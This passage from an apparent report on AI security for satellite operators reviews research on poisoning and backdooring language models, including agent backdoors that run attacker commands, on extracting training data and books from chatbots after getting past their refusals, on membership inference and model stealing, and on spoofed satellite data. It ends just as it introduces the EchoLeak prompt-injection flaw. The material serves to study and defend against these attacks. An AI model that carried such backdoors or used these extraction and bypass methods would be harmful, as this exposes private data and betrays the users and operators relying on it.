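The main experiment covers only one kind of backdoor, so Souly and colleagues tried others. They trained a half-trained public model with 6.9 billion parameters to switch from English to German at a trigger, varying the share of poisoned data from 0.1 to 5 per cent. Success again depended mostly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. The same was true when they fine-tuned a finished chatbot, which means training it further on a small set of example conversations, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the attack's success.

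Part of the reason may be that larger models learn from fewer examples, as Souly and colleagues suggest. Another likely reason is that the trigger rarely occurs in clean text. Adding clean text therefore dilutes the poisoned examples without contradicting them, and a large model has the capacity to learn both.

This reasoning doesn't apply to an attacker who wants to make a model worse across the board. The hundred false readings that raised the battery alarm's threshold by 2.6 °C would raise it by only about 0.03 °C in an archive of a million genuine readings. Language models seem to behave similarly in this respect. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, trained models on data with different shares of poison and measured the loss of quality on clean text. If $\varepsilon$ is the poisoned share and $\Delta$ the relative rise in perplexity,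 they found roughly

$$\Delta \approx C\,\varepsilon^{a},$$

where $C$ and $a$ depend on the model's size and on how long it has trained. So an attacker who adds a fixed number of bad documents to an ever larger corpus does less and less general damage. The count matters for a backdoor with a rare trigger, and the share matters for overall quality. Many real attacks, propaganda among them, probably fall somewhere in between.

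### What the experiment left open

Souly and colleagues made models print gibberish in response to a secret word, which is only a nuisance, because they could measure this behaviour during training. They said that more complex behaviour might need more poison. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested a dangerous backdoor, which was meant to make an agent run a command of the attacker's choosing. They poisoned the web text for models of up to 4 billion parameters, then used clean data to train the models into agents that carry out tasks on a user's computer.

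When poison made up 0.1 per cent of the text and the trigger was one that can occur naturally in a user's request, the 4-billion-parameter agent did so at least once in 32 tries for 92.7 per cent of the test requests. The figure was 10.5 per cent when the trigger was a rare string that the attacker has to plant somewhere. Tests on ordinary tasks did not reveal the backdoor.

In a single training run with only 2,500 poisoned documents, the rare string worked on 1.4 per cent of requests. That is ten times as many documents as in the gibberish experiment, though they were much shorter and contained about the same amount of text in total. So 250 documents are not enough for every kind of backdoor. Hu and colleagues trained every size of model on the same 100 billion tokens, so their work does not settle whether an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned documents or on their percentage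 of the training data.

The agent experiment bears on whether a backdoor survives later training. Companies turn a raw language model into a chatbot or agent by training it further on more carefully chosen data. Souly and colleagues did not put their poisoned models through a realistic version of this process, but they saw the language-switching backdoor fade slowly as they trained on more clean text. In the agent experiment the backdoor hardly faded, with a success rate of 92.0 per cent after the first later round and 92.7 per cent after the last. Those later rounds contained no poison, which is less safe to assume if a company also trains on ratings from its users.

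Graf and colleagues found nearly the opposite for opinions. They poisoned the training text of models with up to 1.3 billion parameters to favour one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. Before chatbot training, the largest model with 0.1 per cent poison preferred the favoured company in 71.5 per cent of test pairs, compared with 52.5 per cent for a clean model. After ordinary chatbot training, the figures were 54.0 and 51.3 per cent. The effect also faded more in larger models, whereas the agent backdoor grew stronger with model size.

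The two experiments differ in too many ways to be sure why. One plausible explanation is that chatbot training changes how a model answers ordinary questions, including those about aircraft makers, but rarely includes the secret trigger, and so is unlikely to correct the model's response to it.

The 250-document experiment also skipped filtering, since the poison went straight into the training data. At the inclusion rate that Graf and colleagues estimate for comments, an attacker would have to try to post on roughly 190,000 pages to get 250 documents through, which is a lot of work but feasible with automated posting. Some developers now have a language model rewrite web pages before training on them. When Graf and colleagues tested this, the rewriting removed the gibberish attack but kept about two-thirds of the false claims, so an attacker can spread a plausible lie more easily than break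 the model.

None of this 2026 work used a model larger than 13 billion parameters, so applying its results to the largest commercial models is still an extrapolation. A corpus of 20 trillion tokens is 77 times the largest one Souly and colleagues used. If their finding held at that size, 250 documents would make up about 0.000002 per cent of the corpus.

### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to poison language models through the web is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Kremlin news sites named after the Russian word for "truth". The French agency VIGINUM exposed the network in February 2024. The network published more than 3.6 million articles that year, according to figures from the American Sunlight Project, a disinformation research group, cited in Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025).

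Hardly anyone seems to read the sites. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, the American Sunlight Project concludes from their missing search functions, broken scrolling and obvious mistranslations that they are meant for crawlers. That's plausible, although cheap automated publishing would produce the same faults. Leaked documents from a separate Russian operation, the Social Design Agency, are clearer evidence of such an intention. They include a plan for some 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany, partly to "train" six AI platforms, according to Glavcom's *Росія намагалася навчити чат-ботів просувати свої наративи*, a Ukrainian summary of Bloomberg's reporting.

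In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, tested ten chatbots with 15 false stories from the Pravda network, and the chatbots repeated them in about a third of their answers. The test can't show that the articles had entered the chatbots' training data, although Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) interpreted it that way. Many chatbots search the web while composing an answer, and can repeat a page that went online the same morning. The page is then part of the input $x$, in the notation used earlier, and the parameters $\theta$ haven't changed. According to The Decoder, some of the stories were as recent as February 2025, which was almost certainly too late for any of the tested models to have trained on them.

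Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) describe the two explanations. One is "grooming", in which propagandists post text in the hope that it ends up in training data. The other is a data void, a topic that reliable sources hardly cover, so a chatbot uses whatever it finds, even if that text was never in its training data.

#### What live search brings in

There is good evidence that chatbots retrieve pages from the Pravda network and similar sites while answering. Claude supplied almost a tenth of the referral traffic to one of the network's sites, News Pravda, in the last quarter of 2025, according to Channel 24's Ukrainian news report *Найпопулярніші чат-боти піарять сайти з російською пропагандою*. This traffic comes from readers following links the chatbot gave them, which suggests that it found the pages through live search.

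How often this happens depends heavily on the question. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports on a test of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, using topics that GDI, which tracks disinformation, picked because they had little or no mainstream coverage. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70 per cent of 128 answers. Because of how the topics were chosen, the figure is a poor guide to everyday questions. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* reports that when journalists at the German broadcaster NDR put 30 queries to chatbots, only two answers cited the network.

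#### What a model may have learned

There is less evidence about training. *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), by the Atlantic Council's research group DFRLab, traces the network's main English-language site in Common Crawl. The archive held 37 of the site's articles in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. The text has therefore reached a source of training data for many developers.

It is unknown whether any model learned from Pravda's articles. DFRLab tests for this by giving a model the opening sentence of an article and checking whether it continues with the rest word for word. The test works best on a raw model without chatbot training. The raw model DFRLab used, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, was trained on text only up to December 2023, and most of Pravda's articles are newer than that.

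They could test older propaganda, with mixed results. The model reproduced almost verbatim an article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American "biolabs" in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times in 2023. It reproduced nothing from another Russian site, Reliable Russian News, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of its pages. Meta may have filtered the site out, or the model may have picked up some of its claims without memorising the wording, which this test would miss. Common Crawl archived most pages from Glassbridge, a pro-Chinese network, without their text, because the text loads through a script, as it does in advertisements.

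The experiment with Boeing and Airbus is a closer match for Pravda's 40,000 articles than the gibberish experiment with its 250 documents. The gibberish backdoor depended on a string that clean text doesn't contain, whereas Pravda's articles make claims about Ukraine, NATO and elections, on which the same crawl usually holds a great deal of other text. In the Boeing and Airbus experiment, chatbot training removed most of the effect. The danger is probably greatest in small languages and on obscure local stories, where there is little other text to compete with Pravda's and live search also does worst.

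The two routes call for different defences. A company can block a known propaganda site from its chatbot's search results in an afternoon. Removing what a model has already learned is much harder. DFRLab argues that only complete retraining will do it, but the language-switching backdoor faded slowly, which suggests that further training on clean text may sometimes help.

It's easier to filter the text beforehand. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), which presents a language model for European languages, describes filtering the model's Russian-language data by topic and removing domains under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network's. A list of banned domains is easy to apply, but it won't catch a Pravda story that somebody has copied into Wikipedia, and the NDR journalists warn that the network exploits Wikipedia as well.

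## Recovering training data and models by querying a deployed system

An attacker who uses data extraction or membership inference queries the finished model to get information out of its training data, whereas poisoning puts something into that data. In the notation used earlier, the attacker chooses inputs $x$, observes the outputs $f_\theta(x)$, and tries to infer the parameters $\theta$ or the training data $D$.

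Weber and Franke list two such risks for the operational phase, loss of historic mission data and loss of the model itself, and apply both to all six of their categories of space application. They think the most likely attacker is an insider who is allowed to use the AI system but not to see the mission data. Such an insider could get around the archive's access controls by recovering the data from the model.

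### What a language model memorises

A language model trains by predicting the next token in a text. It improves mostly by learning general patterns, but it can also reduce its error by storing in its parameters passages that appear often in the training data. A suitable prompt can then make the model reproduce such a passage word for word.

Researchers have two ways to measure how much training data can be recovered from a model. The first is the completion test that DFRLab ran on Russian propaganda, which gives the model the real beginning of a passage and checks whether it produces the rest. Given about 50 tokens, many models can complete roughly 1 per cent of their training data. But an attacker usually doesn't have the beginning of the passage, so the second measure counts only what someone can extract without seeing the training data.

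Nasr, Carlini and colleagues took the second approach in *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023). They began with nine open models whose training data is public, prompted them with random scraps of Wikipedia, and collected a billion tokens of output from each. Between 0.16 and 1.44 per cent of the output belonged to passages of at least 50 tokens (about 38 words) that also appeared in the training data. They chose 50 tokens because, apart from quotations, news articles written after the datasets were compiled never shared more than 25 tokens in a row with those datasets.

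ChatGPT at first looked much safer, at 0.02 per cent. Then the researchers found a kind of request that made it drop its conversational style and produce text as a raw language model would. For $200 they recovered more than 10,000 different passages, the longest over 4,000 characters. OpenAI keeps its training data secret, so they compared the output with nine terabytes of public web text. This comparison probably missed a lot, because when they searched the web manually for 494 outputs they found matches for 150, but only 70 had matches in the nine terabytes. They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details such as phone numbers and e-mail addresses, and 16.9 per cent contained memorised ones.

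The technique worked on only one model, and the researchers gave OpenAI 90 days to respond before publishing it. The more lasting finding is that training ChatGPT to act as a chatbot had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

### Whole books from commercial models

By 2025, AI companies had added refusals and filters to stop their systems from reciting copyrighted text. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four of these systems in August and September 2025. They gave each one the first sentence or two of a book, asked it to continue, and then kept asking for more without supplying any more of the book's text. They counted only near-verbatim passages of at least 100 words, in the right order.

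These are the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*:

| System | Did the researchers have to get around a refusal first? | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage | Cost of the requests for more text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Yes, 258 attempts | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | No | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | No | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
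| GPT-4.1 | Yes, 5,179 attempts | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

The table shouldn't be read as a ranking of the systems, because the researchers used different settings for each and report the best run. GPT-4.1's 4 per cent is still about 3,200 words. The model refused to continue at the end of the first chapter, but that refusal is weak evidence of how much of the book its parameters contain. Its refusals were also inconsistent, as the same request sometimes succeeded after a delay.

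The researchers tried thirteen books, and most experiments recovered 10 per cent or less of the text, but Claude reproduced over 94 per cent of four books, two of them still in copyright. Extraction failed on all four systems for *The Duchess War*, a romance novel, and for a novel published in July 2025, after all four models had been trained. The failure on the later novel is evidence that the method doesn't mistake text a model invents for text it has memorised.

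Ahmed and colleagues mostly chose books that an open model was already known to have memorised heavily. Famous novels are widely copied and quoted online. The experiment therefore shows that refusals and filters are weak protection for well-memorised text, but it is a poor guide to the risk for a document that appears in the corpus only once.

### Does a perfect confidence score give a record away?

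Many models output a confidence score with each answer, for example "fault, 97 per cent". Weber and Franke warn that an attacker could keep changing an input until the score is perfect, which they say indicates a likely match with a training record. Training does raise a model's confidence on the examples it sees, but a model is also confident about new inputs that are easy.

Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021), in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*, tested how reliably a model's confidence shows whether a picture was in its training set. They trained an image classifier on 25,000 pictures and held back another 25,000. For each picture they computed the loss, $\ell = -\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives to the correct label, so a low loss means high confidence. Guessing that low-loss pictures came from the training set was right 60 per cent of the time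 overall. But among the 1 per cent of pictures with the lowest loss, only 48 per cent came from the training set, slightly below the 50 per cent expected by chance.

The rule worked in the other direction, since the 1 per cent of pictures with the highest loss were all ones the model had never seen. Low confidence can therefore show that a record was not in the training data, but a perfect score on its own is very weak evidence that it was. An attacker who keeps altering an input to raise the score may also produce an evasion input, which the model classifies with great confidence although it resembles nothing in the archive.

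Searching for high-scoring inputs did work in the 2015 attack on face recognition mentioned earlier, but each category there was one person, so an input that scored highly looked like that person. Carlini and colleagues describe such attacks as recovering a category's general features, not individual training examples.

### Comparing two explanations for a score

A better test asks how confident the model would have been without the record. To estimate this, the attacker trains a number of similar models, called shadow or reference models, some with the record in their training data and some without it. This gives two distributions of losses for that one record. The attacker then looks up the loss $\ell$ from the real model and compares how likely it is under each:

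$$\Lambda = \frac{p(\ell \mid \text{record in the training data})}{p(\ell \mid \text{record not in the training data})}.$$

A ratio far above 1 suggests the record was in the training data. Carlini and colleagues assume both distributions are bell curves, so the attacker only has to estimate the average and standard deviation of each.

Two invented patients at the clinic from the first section serve as examples. The first has a common illness. Shadow models trained on her record have an average loss of 0.10 on it, and those trained without it average 0.12, both with a standard deviation of 0.05. The clinic's model has a loss of 0.10 on her record, which is a confidence of about 90 per cent. The likelihood ratio is only 1.08, so the attacker has learned almost nothing about whether the model was trained on her record.

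The second patient has a rare disease. Models trained with his record have an average loss of 0.5 on it, with a standard deviation of 0.2. For models trained without it, the figures are 2.0 and 0.5. The clinic's model has a loss of 0.6, which is a confidence of only 55 per cent, but the likelihood ratio is about 110. This is much stronger evidence that the record was in the training data than the first patient's higher confidence, because a model trained without the second patient's record would hardly ever have a loss that low.

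The comparison is still widely used. *A Unified Perspective on Adversarial Membership Manipulation in Vision Models* (2026) calls it the state of the art when the attacker can train enough shadow models. *Membership Inference Attacks on Sequence Models* (2025) notes that attacks without this per-record adjustment can't reliably tell easy unseen data from hard training data.

### Why false alarms matter so much

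Researchers usually scored these attacks by average accuracy, but Carlini and colleagues object to this measure. They compare two hypothetical attacks. One identifies 0.1 per cent of people with certainty and guesses at random for everyone else, while the other is right 50.05 per cent of the time for everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first does anyone real harm.

They recommend reporting the true positive rate (the share of training records the attack correctly identifies) at a very low false positive rate (the share of other records it mistakes for training records), such as 0.1 per cent. To see why, suppose an attacker has details of 100,000 people, 1,000 of whom attended the clinic.

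| Attack | True positive rate | False positive rate | Patients found | Others wrongly named | Chance that a named person is a patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent guesses | 60% | 40% | 600 | 39,600 | 1.5% |
| Rare guesses | 5% | 0.01% | 50 | about 10 | 83% |

The first attack finds twelve times as many patients as the second, but its list is unusable. The second exposes 50 people even though it misses 95 per cent of the patients. At low false positive rates, the likelihood comparison succeeded ten times as often as earlier attacks. The simple low-loss rule found no training pictures at a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent.

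### Weak results on large language models

Shadow models are affordable for a small classifier, but training even one large language model is extremely expensive. Most researchers have therefore tried cheaper attacks on language models, and these often did no better than guessing. Some studies reported good results, but many of those results came from comparing old text that the model had trained on with newer text that it had not, a test that an attack can pass by recognising the date of the text.

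Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran the full attack in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training more than 4,000 reference models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters each. They report the AUC, the probability that the attack gives a random training record a higher score than a random unseen one. An AUC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect.

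Under ordinary training conditions, in which the model sees each text once, the highest AUC was 0.699, for a model with 85 million parameters. The largest model had an AUC of 0.553, and exposure did not consistently rise or fall with model size. The AUC is an average over all false positive rates, a weakness that Carlini and colleagues criticise, so a low value doesn't rule out a few confident identifications.

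Repetition made more difference than size. Hayes and colleagues trained one small model once on a full dataset and another twice on half of it, so the total amount of text was the same. The AUC was 0.620 for the first model and 0.744 for the second. Examples from late in training also tended to be easier to identify than early ones.

They found no correlation between how well membership inference worked on a text and whether they could extract it, so a poor membership result doesn't show that a model is safe from extraction. Extraction can itself establish membership, because a model that recites thousands of words of a novel was almost certainly trained on them. Ahmed and colleagues can therefore claim that the text they recovered was in the training data, although none of the four companies has published a list of what it trained on. Texts that the models didn't recite may also have been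 in the training data.

### Copying the model itself

Some attackers want the model more than the training data, perhaps to avoid paying for each query or to find inputs that a fraud detector will miss. *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) showed that simple models can be very easy to copy by querying them.

A logistic regression multiplies each input by a weight, adds a constant called the intercept, and converts the sum to a probability between 0 and 1. Take a fault detector with two inputs, weights 2 and −1, and an intercept of 0.5:

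$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(2x_1 - x_2 + 0.5)}}.$$

The attacker knows the model has this form but doesn't know the three numbers. Taking the log-odds, $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, undoes the conversion and recovers the original sum, so each query gives one linear equation.

| Query $(x_1, x_2)$ | Probability returned | Log-odds | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | $b = 0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | $w_1 + b = 2.5$ |
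| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | $w_2 + b = -0.5$ |

Subtracting the first equation from the other two gives $w_1 = 2$ and $w_2 = -1$. Three queries are enough to recover the whole model, however many records it was trained on. In general, recovering a model with $d$ inputs takes $d+1$ queries.

Tramèr and colleagues needed 41 queries on average to copy logistic regressions of this kind. Amazon's machine-learning service processed inputs before they reached the model, and the attacker had to work out how, so copying a model that predicts income took 1,485 queries. This took two and a half minutes and cost 15 cents. They attacked only models in their own accounts. The method also worked on small neural networks, with several thousand queries. The number of queries grows with the number of parameters, so the method isn't a practical way to copy a large language model.

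The survey *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022) points out that the attacker also has to know the type of model. An attacker can reduce this obstacle by saving one set of answers, fitting each likely type of model to them, and keeping the one that best predicts answers it wasn't fitted to.

A stolen model also makes it easier to recover the training data. Reconstructing the faces of all 40 people in a face-recognition system by querying it directly would have taken about 800,000 queries. Tramèr and colleagues used 41,216 queries to copy the model, then reconstructed the faces from the copy on their own computer, where the system's operator could not limit or log their queries.

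### Withholding the confidence score

Weber and Franke's first control against both risks is to output only the answer, without a score. They cite Tramèr's finding that attacks can then need up to 100 times as many queries. That figure is for models with more than two categories; for simple two-category models, it was about 50 times.

An attack remains possible even if the small fault detector answers only "fault" or "normal", because the attacker can look for the point where the answer changes. At $x_1 = 0$, the answer changes at $x_2 = 0.5$, and the attacker can find this point to within a thousandth by halving the interval between 0 and 1 ten times. Another ten halvings along the other axis locate the change at $x_1 = -0.25$. Two points determine the boundary line, so after about twenty queries the attacker can predict every answer. The size of the weights stays hidden, because doubling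 all three numbers would give the same line, but an attacker who only wants to avoid the alarm doesn't need it.

Rounding the score is a compromise, but it gives little protection. If the detector reports whole percentages, the three original queries give weights of 1.95 and −0.98 and an intercept of 0.49. Tramèr and colleagues found that rounding to four or five decimal places made no difference. Rounding to two or three places weakened the attack, but it still did far better than attacks that didn't use scores.

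Membership inference can also work from answers alone, though Carlini and colleagues left open whether it does so at low false positive rates. Withholding probabilities makes little sense when the answers themselves reveal training data, and Ahmed and colleagues recovered books without seeing any probabilities. It also makes little sense for a forecasting model, because the numbers are the output the operator wants.

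### Rate limits and access control

Weber and Franke also propose limiting users with lower privileges to the number of queries they legitimately need. This works better when the system returns labels without confidence scores. Nobody would notice the 41 queries needed with scores, but the best label-only method for two-category models took about 2,050, or three weeks at 100 a day. A faster method reached 99 per cent agreement with the original model after 827 queries, or just over a week.

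How well a request limit protects memorised text depends on how many requests it takes to extract it. A limit of 100 requests a day would have stretched the 5,179 attempts on GPT-4.1 to nearly two months, but 52 requests, which fit within one day's limit, were enough to extract most of a novel from Grok 3. Limits per account also do little against someone with many accounts, which are easier to get on a public service than inside a control centre.

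Access control that allows connections only from the local network or a secure remote link blocks most outsiders. It is probably the most useful of these measures for a satellite operator, because few people need to use its fault detector. It does not stop the insider whom Weber and Franke worry about most, because that person has a legitimate account.

### Removing duplicates

Deduplication changes what the model learns, while the measures above control access to it. Repetition makes records easier to identify, so removing repeated copies from the training data should help.

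It is unclear how well deduplicating training data prevents a model from reproducing it. Nasr and colleagues tested open models including two sizes of Pythia, each in an ordinary version and one trained on deduplicated data. In both sizes, memorised text made up a larger share of the deduplicated version's output. For the larger size, the share was 0.60 per cent, compared with 0.55 per cent for the ordinary version. One possible reason is that deduplication tends to remove copies of whole documents and misses a paragraph that many different documents quote. Deduplication is sensible and takes few resources, but these results give no grounds for relying on it.

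### Differential privacy and its price

Differential privacy is the only one of these defences that comes with a mathematical guarantee. It requires random noise in training, so that the result depends very little on any single record. Formally, let $D$ and $D'$ be two datasets that differ in one record. A training algorithm $A$ is $(\varepsilon, \delta)$-differentially private if, for every set $S$ of possible models,

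$$\Pr[A(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D') \in S] + \delta.$$

A small $\varepsilon$ means strong privacy, and $\delta$ is a tiny allowance for failure. The definition puts a ceiling on any membership attack:

$$\text{true positive rate} \le e^{\varepsilon} \times \text{false positive rate} + \delta.$$

With $\varepsilon = 1$ and a false positive rate of 0.1 per cent, no attack can identify more than about 0.27 per cent of the training records, however many shadow models the attacker trains. With $\varepsilon = 8$ the calculated limit is above 100 per cent, so the guarantee no longer constrains this attack. Calling a product "differentially private" without giving $\varepsilon$ is therefore not very informative.

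Differential privacy reduces accuracy, especially for small datasets. Suppose an operator wants to publish the average of $n$ battery temperatures, all between 0 and 40 °C. Changing one reading can move the average by at most $40/n$ degrees, and the standard method adds random noise with a typical size of $40/(n\varepsilon)$. For 10,000 readings and $\varepsilon = 1$, the noise is about 0.004 °C, which is negligible. For 20 readings from past faults, it is about 2 °C, as much as the battery's temperature normally varies.

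To train a neural network privately, the algorithm likewise limits how far each example can move the parameters and adds noise to every step. This probably reduces accuracy mainly on unusual cases. Carlini and colleagues point to research suggesting that a model may have to memorise some examples to perform as well as possible. A fault that has happened only once may well be one of those examples.

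Differential privacy also doesn't stop anyone from copying the model. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of an algorithm that ignores its training data and sets every weight to zero. The algorithm is perfectly private, but an attacker can still recover all the weights.

### Archives of past incidents

None of these experiments used mission records, so their relevance to a satellite operator is an inference. How much an incident archive could leak depends largely on what the model outputs.

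An insider could find the simple battery detector's alarm threshold to within 0.02 °C by halving the interval between 20 and 40 °C ten times. Knowing the threshold would help the insider keep a fault from triggering the alarm, but it reveals only one number about the archive.

An assistant trained on written incident reports is a more serious risk, because it can repeat their text. *Harry Potter* was easy to recover because there were thousands of copies of it. An incident report has fewer copies, but parts of it may reappear in the review board's minutes, the monthly summary and the revised procedure, and engineers often run through a small archive several times during training. Incidents are also rare and unlike the rest of the data, so they resemble the clinic's second patient more than its first.

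Weber and Franke note that an attacker who already knows part of a report may be able to fill in the rest. Someone who knows the date of a failure and the unit that failed could try a list of possible causes and see which one the model gives an unexpectedly high probability. If the operator retrains soon after an incident, comparing the old and new versions of the model may narrow the list further.

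Differential privacy usually protects individual records, but a fault that lasts a day fills 144 records at one reading every ten minutes. Protection of $\varepsilon = 0.1$ per reading can weaken to $\varepsilon = 14.4$ for the whole incident, which is practically no protection. To protect whole incidents, the operator would have to treat each one as a single record, and would then have so few records that the noise might make the model useless.

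Leaving written reports out of the training data is simpler. The assistant can instead search the archive when a user asks a question and open only the reports that user may read. The model then has no incident reports to memorise, although an attacker may still trick the assistant into revealing what it is reading.

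## False production data: spoofed satellite signals and an e-mail that instructed an assistant

An assistant that searches an archive instead of memorising it still processes whatever the search returns, and a fault detector still processes whatever the antenna receives. An attacker who controls that input $x$ can make the output $f_\theta(x)$ wrong or harmful without changing the parameters $\theta$ or the training data. Researchers have devised such attacks through a satellite's radio link and an office worker's mailbox.

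### A stronger signal near the dish

NASA's satellites Terra and Aqua, launched in 1999 and 2002, carry an instrument called MODIS that measures visible and infrared light from the ground. Software searches the infrared data for hot spots, and a NASA service called FIRMS publishes the results as a map of active fires and sends alerts to users in more than 160 countries. The satellites broadcast without encryption so that scientists can set up their own receiving stations, and they have set up 168.

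Nothing in the broadcast proves that it came from the satellite. *Firefly* (Salkield, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) shows how an attacker could exploit this by overshadowing. The attacker transmits a counterfeit signal near the ground station, strong enough for the receiver to decode it instead of the real one.

The attacker would need a software-defined radio, in which a computer generates the signal. Ordinary models reach 6 GHz, while most satellites of this kind send their data at 8 GHz or above, so the attacker would also need a frequency converter (radio amateurs build them for about $100), an amplifier and an antenna. Salkield and colleagues estimated that the parts would total under $1,000, but they didn't assemble them, and nobody has shown that they would be enough. In a follow-up paper, Salkield, Birnbach and colleagues (2023) warn that the success of cheap radios against satellite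 navigation does not carry over well to other satellite systems.

The researchers did test the software. They ran the same processing programs that NASA uses and changed the infrared values in archived MODIS data from California during the 2015 fires. Random values at chosen places added false fires to the map, while nearly uniform values removed the real ones. In a third test, a data packet of unexpected length crashed the programs, which lost the images they were processing.

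Hiding a fire was easier than inventing one. The software locates each measurement by matching the visible-light picture to a terrain map, and the fire detector runs further checks. An attacker who wants to invent a fire therefore has to start from genuine data and should probably test the result first. To hide a fire, the attacker only has to smooth out the infrared peaks, which is simple enough to do while the satellite passes overhead. But FIRMS also uses data from a third satellite, Suomi NPP, so a fire hidden in one pass should show up in a later one unless the attacker repeats the attack.

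*How Earth Observation Companies Stay Ahead of the Cyber Threat* (Waterman, 2023) reports that the radar-imaging company Capella Space had experienced radio interference with its imaging data. Interference is cruder than spoofing, and an operator is likely to notice it because it spoils the data, whereas a good forgery looks like data from a normal satellite pass.

### Was this an attack on AI?

In Firefly, Salkield and colleagues fed altered files into software and transmitted nothing, although Weber and Franke write that the researchers sent manipulated data to a ground station. Weber and Franke also present Firefly as an early demonstration of an attack on AI in space, but the fire detector, a program called MOD14, is a fixed algorithm as Salkield and colleagues describe it. It checks whether a spot is hotter than its surroundings, distinguishes smoke from cloud, and rules out fires on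 water. They mention no training data or learning.

The case is still relevant to learned models because the attacker falsifies the data before it reaches any detector. A neural network trained to find fires would correctly identify the ones shown in the forged picture. This differs from evasion in the usual sense, where the model misjudges its input.

A simple sum shows how that kind of evasion works. Suppose a classifier takes 10,000 pixels with values between 0 and 1, multiplies each by a weight of either +0.01 or −0.01, and reports a fire if the total passes a threshold. Random noise of 0.01 per pixel typically moves the total by only 0.01, since the ups and downs mostly cancel. An attacker who knows the weights can raise every pixel with a positive weight by 0.01 and lower all the others by the same amount, which moves the total by

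$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.01 = 1.$$

The effect is a hundred times as large, although no pixel has changed more than before. Neural networks are more complicated, but for small changes to one picture they often behave roughly the same way.

Weber and Franke also describe camouflage attacks, which exploit the way many image classifiers shrink large pictures before processing them. The simplest way to shrink a picture tenfold in each direction is to keep one pixel from every block of 100. An attacker who changes only those pixels can produce a picture that shows sheep at full size and a wolf once the program has shrunk it. Weber and Franke expect such tampering mainly from insiders who handle the data on its way to the model, whereas a printed pattern on clothing can hide the wearer from detection software without that access.

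Their main remedy for evasion is adversarial training, in which developers add altered examples to the training set with the correct labels. It wouldn't help against Firefly, because the model already classifies the forged fire data correctly and there is no error for training to fix.

Weber and Franke have separate controls for spoofed signals, but they assign them only to telemetry applications. They put forest-fire detection, the application in their own example, in the image category, so an operator who followed their table exactly would not apply those controls to it.

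### Checking where a signal came from

One of these controls, which Salkield and colleagues also recommend, is to compare the data from several ground stations. The attacker would then have to overshadow every station at once. Comparing data would take little engineering for Terra and Aqua, because many volunteers already receive their signals. The operator of a commercial satellite that transmits to only one station per pass has no second copy of the data to compare.

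Plausibility tests work much better against invented faults than against hidden ones. An attacker who wants a false alarm from the battery detector, which triggers at 26 °C, has to send a high temperature. Under Weber and Franke's rules, a person would then investigate and might discover the forgery. But an attacker can conceal an overheating battery by sending 20 °C, which passes any test for unusual values. Comparing the temperature with the charging current would catch a careless forger, but someone who controls the whole signal can copy all the measurements from an ordinary day.

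Weber and Franke also want operators to guard the area around a ground station and monitor it for suspicious transmissions. Guards can do little about an attacker with a directional antenna outside the fence. Monitoring is more promising, because the attacker has to transmit at high power and the operator can locate the source. If two receivers stand 3 km apart, a signal from a satellite directly overhead reaches both at almost the same moment, but a signal from a ground transmitter in line with them reaches one about 10 microseconds before the other. Salkield and colleagues concede that a sophisticated attacker could adjust the timing, but at a much higher cost.

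Another defence is to recognise the satellite's transmitter by tiny imperfections in its signal. *Watch This Space* (Smailes, Köhler and colleagues, 2023) proposes this for older satellites without cryptographic protection. The method uses a trained model, so its training data also needs protection. *SATversary* (2025) demonstrates an attack that alters the stored data to include the fingerprint of the attacker's transmitter, so that forged messages keep passing as genuine.

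Weber and Franke's list omits digital signatures on the downlink, although Salkield and colleagues call cryptographic authentication the ultimate countermeasure. The satellite would sign the data with a secret key, and anyone could verify the signature with the matching public key. This needn't restrict access, since a signature prevents forgery but leaves the data readable.

Terra and Aqua can't be upgraded in this way. Even JPSS-2, an American weather satellite launched in 2022, has no authenticated downlink. Salkield and colleagues list power and cost among the reasons satellites lack one. Keys also have to stay secret, and those of one Korean weather satellite ended up on the weather agency's public website. A signature doesn't help if the sensor itself is deceived. Weber and Franke mention drones that misbehave or crash when ultrasound disturbs their gyroscopes, and signing the gyroscope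 readings would not make them correct. Signing is still the obvious choice for a new satellite, but for an old one, comparing data from different stations is probably the best value.

### How an e-mail reached confidential files

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant built into Microsoft's office software. When an employee asks it a question, it searches the mailbox, files and chats that the employee can open, and sends what it finds to a language model along with the question. In January 2025 the security company Aim Security reported a flaw in this process, which it called EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711).

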